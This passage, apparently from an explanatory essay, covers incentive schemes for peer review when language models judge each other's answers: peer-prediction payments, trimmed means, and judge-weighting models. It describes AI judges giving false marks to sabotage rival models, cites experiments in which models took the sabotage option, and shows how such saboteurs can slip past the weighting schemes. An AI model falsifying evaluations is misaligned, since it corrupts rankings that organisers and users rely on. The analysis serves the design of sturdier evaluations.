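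The bonus also failed to stop pairs from colluding. In one simulation, an applicant reviewing a friend's proposal ranked it first and reversed the order of the other six. This raised the friend's chance of funding by close to 30% and lowered the applicant's own by about 0.3%.

NSF asked reviewers to rank proposals the way they expected the whole group to rank them, not by their own preference. A reviewer who saw a serious flaw that the others would miss therefore had a reason to ignore it. Naghizadeh and Liu also found that disagreement among reviewers hurt excellent proposals and helped mediocre ones, because a few enthusiastic reviews could lift a mediocre proposal, while disagreement could only lower an excellent one.

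The pilot provides little evidence about whether applicants marked each other down. A short news item, *A radical change in peer review*, reports that the reviews seemed about as good as those from NSF's usual process and that officials were considering whether to extend the scheme.

### Paying for informative reports

Even without rivalry, a reward for simple agreement can make an honest judge lie. Miller and colleagues show this with an example about product ratings that applies equally well to answers. Suppose half of all answers are good and the rest are weak. A judge gets a favourable impression of a good answer 85% of the time and of a weak one 45% of the time. When one judge has an unfavourable impression, the next judge still has a 54% chance of having a favourable one. A judge paid for agreement would therefore report that the answer was good, despite having an unfavourable impression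 of it.

Their method, peer prediction, pays each judge according to how well its report predicts another judge's report. The organiser does the calculation. If the first judge reports a favourable impression, the organiser forecasts a 71% chance that the second judge will too. After an unfavourable report, the forecast is 54%. The first judge's score is

score = ln(the probability that the forecast gave to the second judge's actual report)

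The logarithm of a probability is negative, so scores closer to zero are better. A judge with an unfavourable impression expects a score of −0.69 for reporting it and −0.75 for claiming the opposite. The unfavourable report scores better because it gives the organiser a more accurate forecast, even though the second judge will probably disagree with it.

A judge that gains from a false report may still lie, but the organiser can increase the payments to deter this. If the judge liked a rival's answer, reporting the opposite lowers the judge's expected score by about 0.065. To outweigh a gain of 2 from sabotage, the organiser must pay at least 31 per point of score. The deterrence condition is the same as before, except that the expected loss of payment replaces the audit and the penalty.

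### When the second judge is also a rival

Miller and colleagues proved only that honesty is a judge's best choice if the other judges are honest. Suppose a judge liked the leading model's answer, but the second judge is another rival of the leader. The first judge's expected scores are:

| First judge's report | Second judge is honest | Second judge always marks the leader down |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable (honest) | −0.60 | −1.24 |
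| Unfavourable (false) | −0.67 | −0.77 |

If the second judge always marks the leader down, the first judge scores 0.48 points more for a false report than for an honest one. At 31 per point, the organiser would pay the first judge about 15 more for joining the sabotage, on top of the 2 it already stood to gain. This can happen without a secret agreement, because each rival has its own reason to mark the leader down.

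With these numbers, if more than 12% of the judges mark the leader down whatever they think of the answer, the payments alone make a false report more profitable than an honest one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, language models outside rings took the sabotage option in about 10–20% of cases, though a judge that does so only some of the time would distort the payments less than one that always does.

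Shared errors cause a similar problem without any dishonesty. Peer prediction assumes that, among answers of equal quality, one judge's error does not help predict another's. Language-model judges often make the same mistakes. For example, a judge might expect the others to overrate a long answer and earn more by overrating it too. Miller and colleagues compare this to employees who tell their boss what they think the boss wants to hear. They suggest asking for separate ratings on each aspect that affects other judges' opinions. An organiser could ask for separate marks for length and correctness, but would have to know about the shared bias first.

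Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing the second judge at random after all the reports are in, which makes collusion harder. They would call in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious. Random choice does not help if every possible second judge is a rival. It would be better to use a judge with no stake in the ranking, or to pay contestants for predicting human marks on a random sample of answers. The organiser would then need human marks only for the sample.

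Another possibility is to combine such payments with an impartial rule. Fischer and Klimm point out that the NSF deliberately let applicants' reviews affect their own chances, which makes it very hard to prove that honest reviewing is in an applicant's interest. An impartial rule removes the gain from a false mark, and peer prediction could then give judges a reason to be careful. The reward would have to be something other than a higher rank, such as money, because otherwise a model's marks would again affect its own rank.

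### Trimming marks and weighting judges

An organiser can also limit the damage from a false mark, without finding out who gave it, by using a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest. Suppose five judges give an answer marks of 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7, and one then changes a 9 to a 0. The ordinary average falls from 8.2 to 6.4, while the trimmed mean falls only from 8.33 to 7.67. The false mark still lowers the trimmed mean because the organiser now discards the 0 instead of the honest 7.

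Leaving out the highest and lowest marks protects against one extreme judge but not several. If both judges who gave a 9 change it to a 0, the trimmed mean falls to 5. Trimming also discards the mark of an honest judge who was the only one to notice an error. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a trimmed mean removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50 reviewers, which is useful for such a simple measure but leaves most of the advantage.

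A more elaborate approach gives better judges more influence. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the quality of the contestants and the reliability of the judges together, from pairwise comparisons alone. In their model, the probability that judge k prefers contestant i to contestant j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

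Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the contestants' qualities, and γₖ measures how well judge k tells good answers from bad ones. If i is better than j by one unit, a judge with a γ of 3 prefers i 95% of the time, one with a γ of 1 does so 73% of the time, and one with a γ of 0.05 is almost guessing. The method finds the values that best fit all the verdicts, so judges who guess have little effect on the ranking.

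On Chatbot Arena data, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. In a mixed group of eight judges, estimates of γ ranged from 0.05 to 3.5, and the two judges the researchers had chosen for their quality had the highest estimates.

The method is good at finding careless judges but poorly suited to finding saboteurs. Xu and colleagues assume that language-model judges rarely act as adversaries, and they give each judge a single γ for all its verdicts. A judge that is accurate about everyone except one rival can therefore keep a high weight. With n contestants, and no judge voting on its own answers, the share of a judge's comparisons that involve one particular rival is

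2/(n − 1)

Any one rival appears in 18% of a judge's comparisons with 12 models and 4.5% with 45, the number in Xu and colleagues' largest dataset. With 45 models, if a judge that is normally right 90% of the time always votes against a rival that should have won every comparison, its overall accuracy falls only to about 86%. The method gives its false votes about that rival nearly as much weight as its honest votes about the others. The most accurate judges are often the strongest contestants too, so the weighting may give the most influence to the models competing for first place.

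An organiser could extend the model with a separate adjustment for how each judge treats each contestant. This would show when one judge rates a rival much lower than the other judges do, but not whether the reason is strategy or taste. Like the correction towards the judges' average, it would fail if most judges marked the same rival down.
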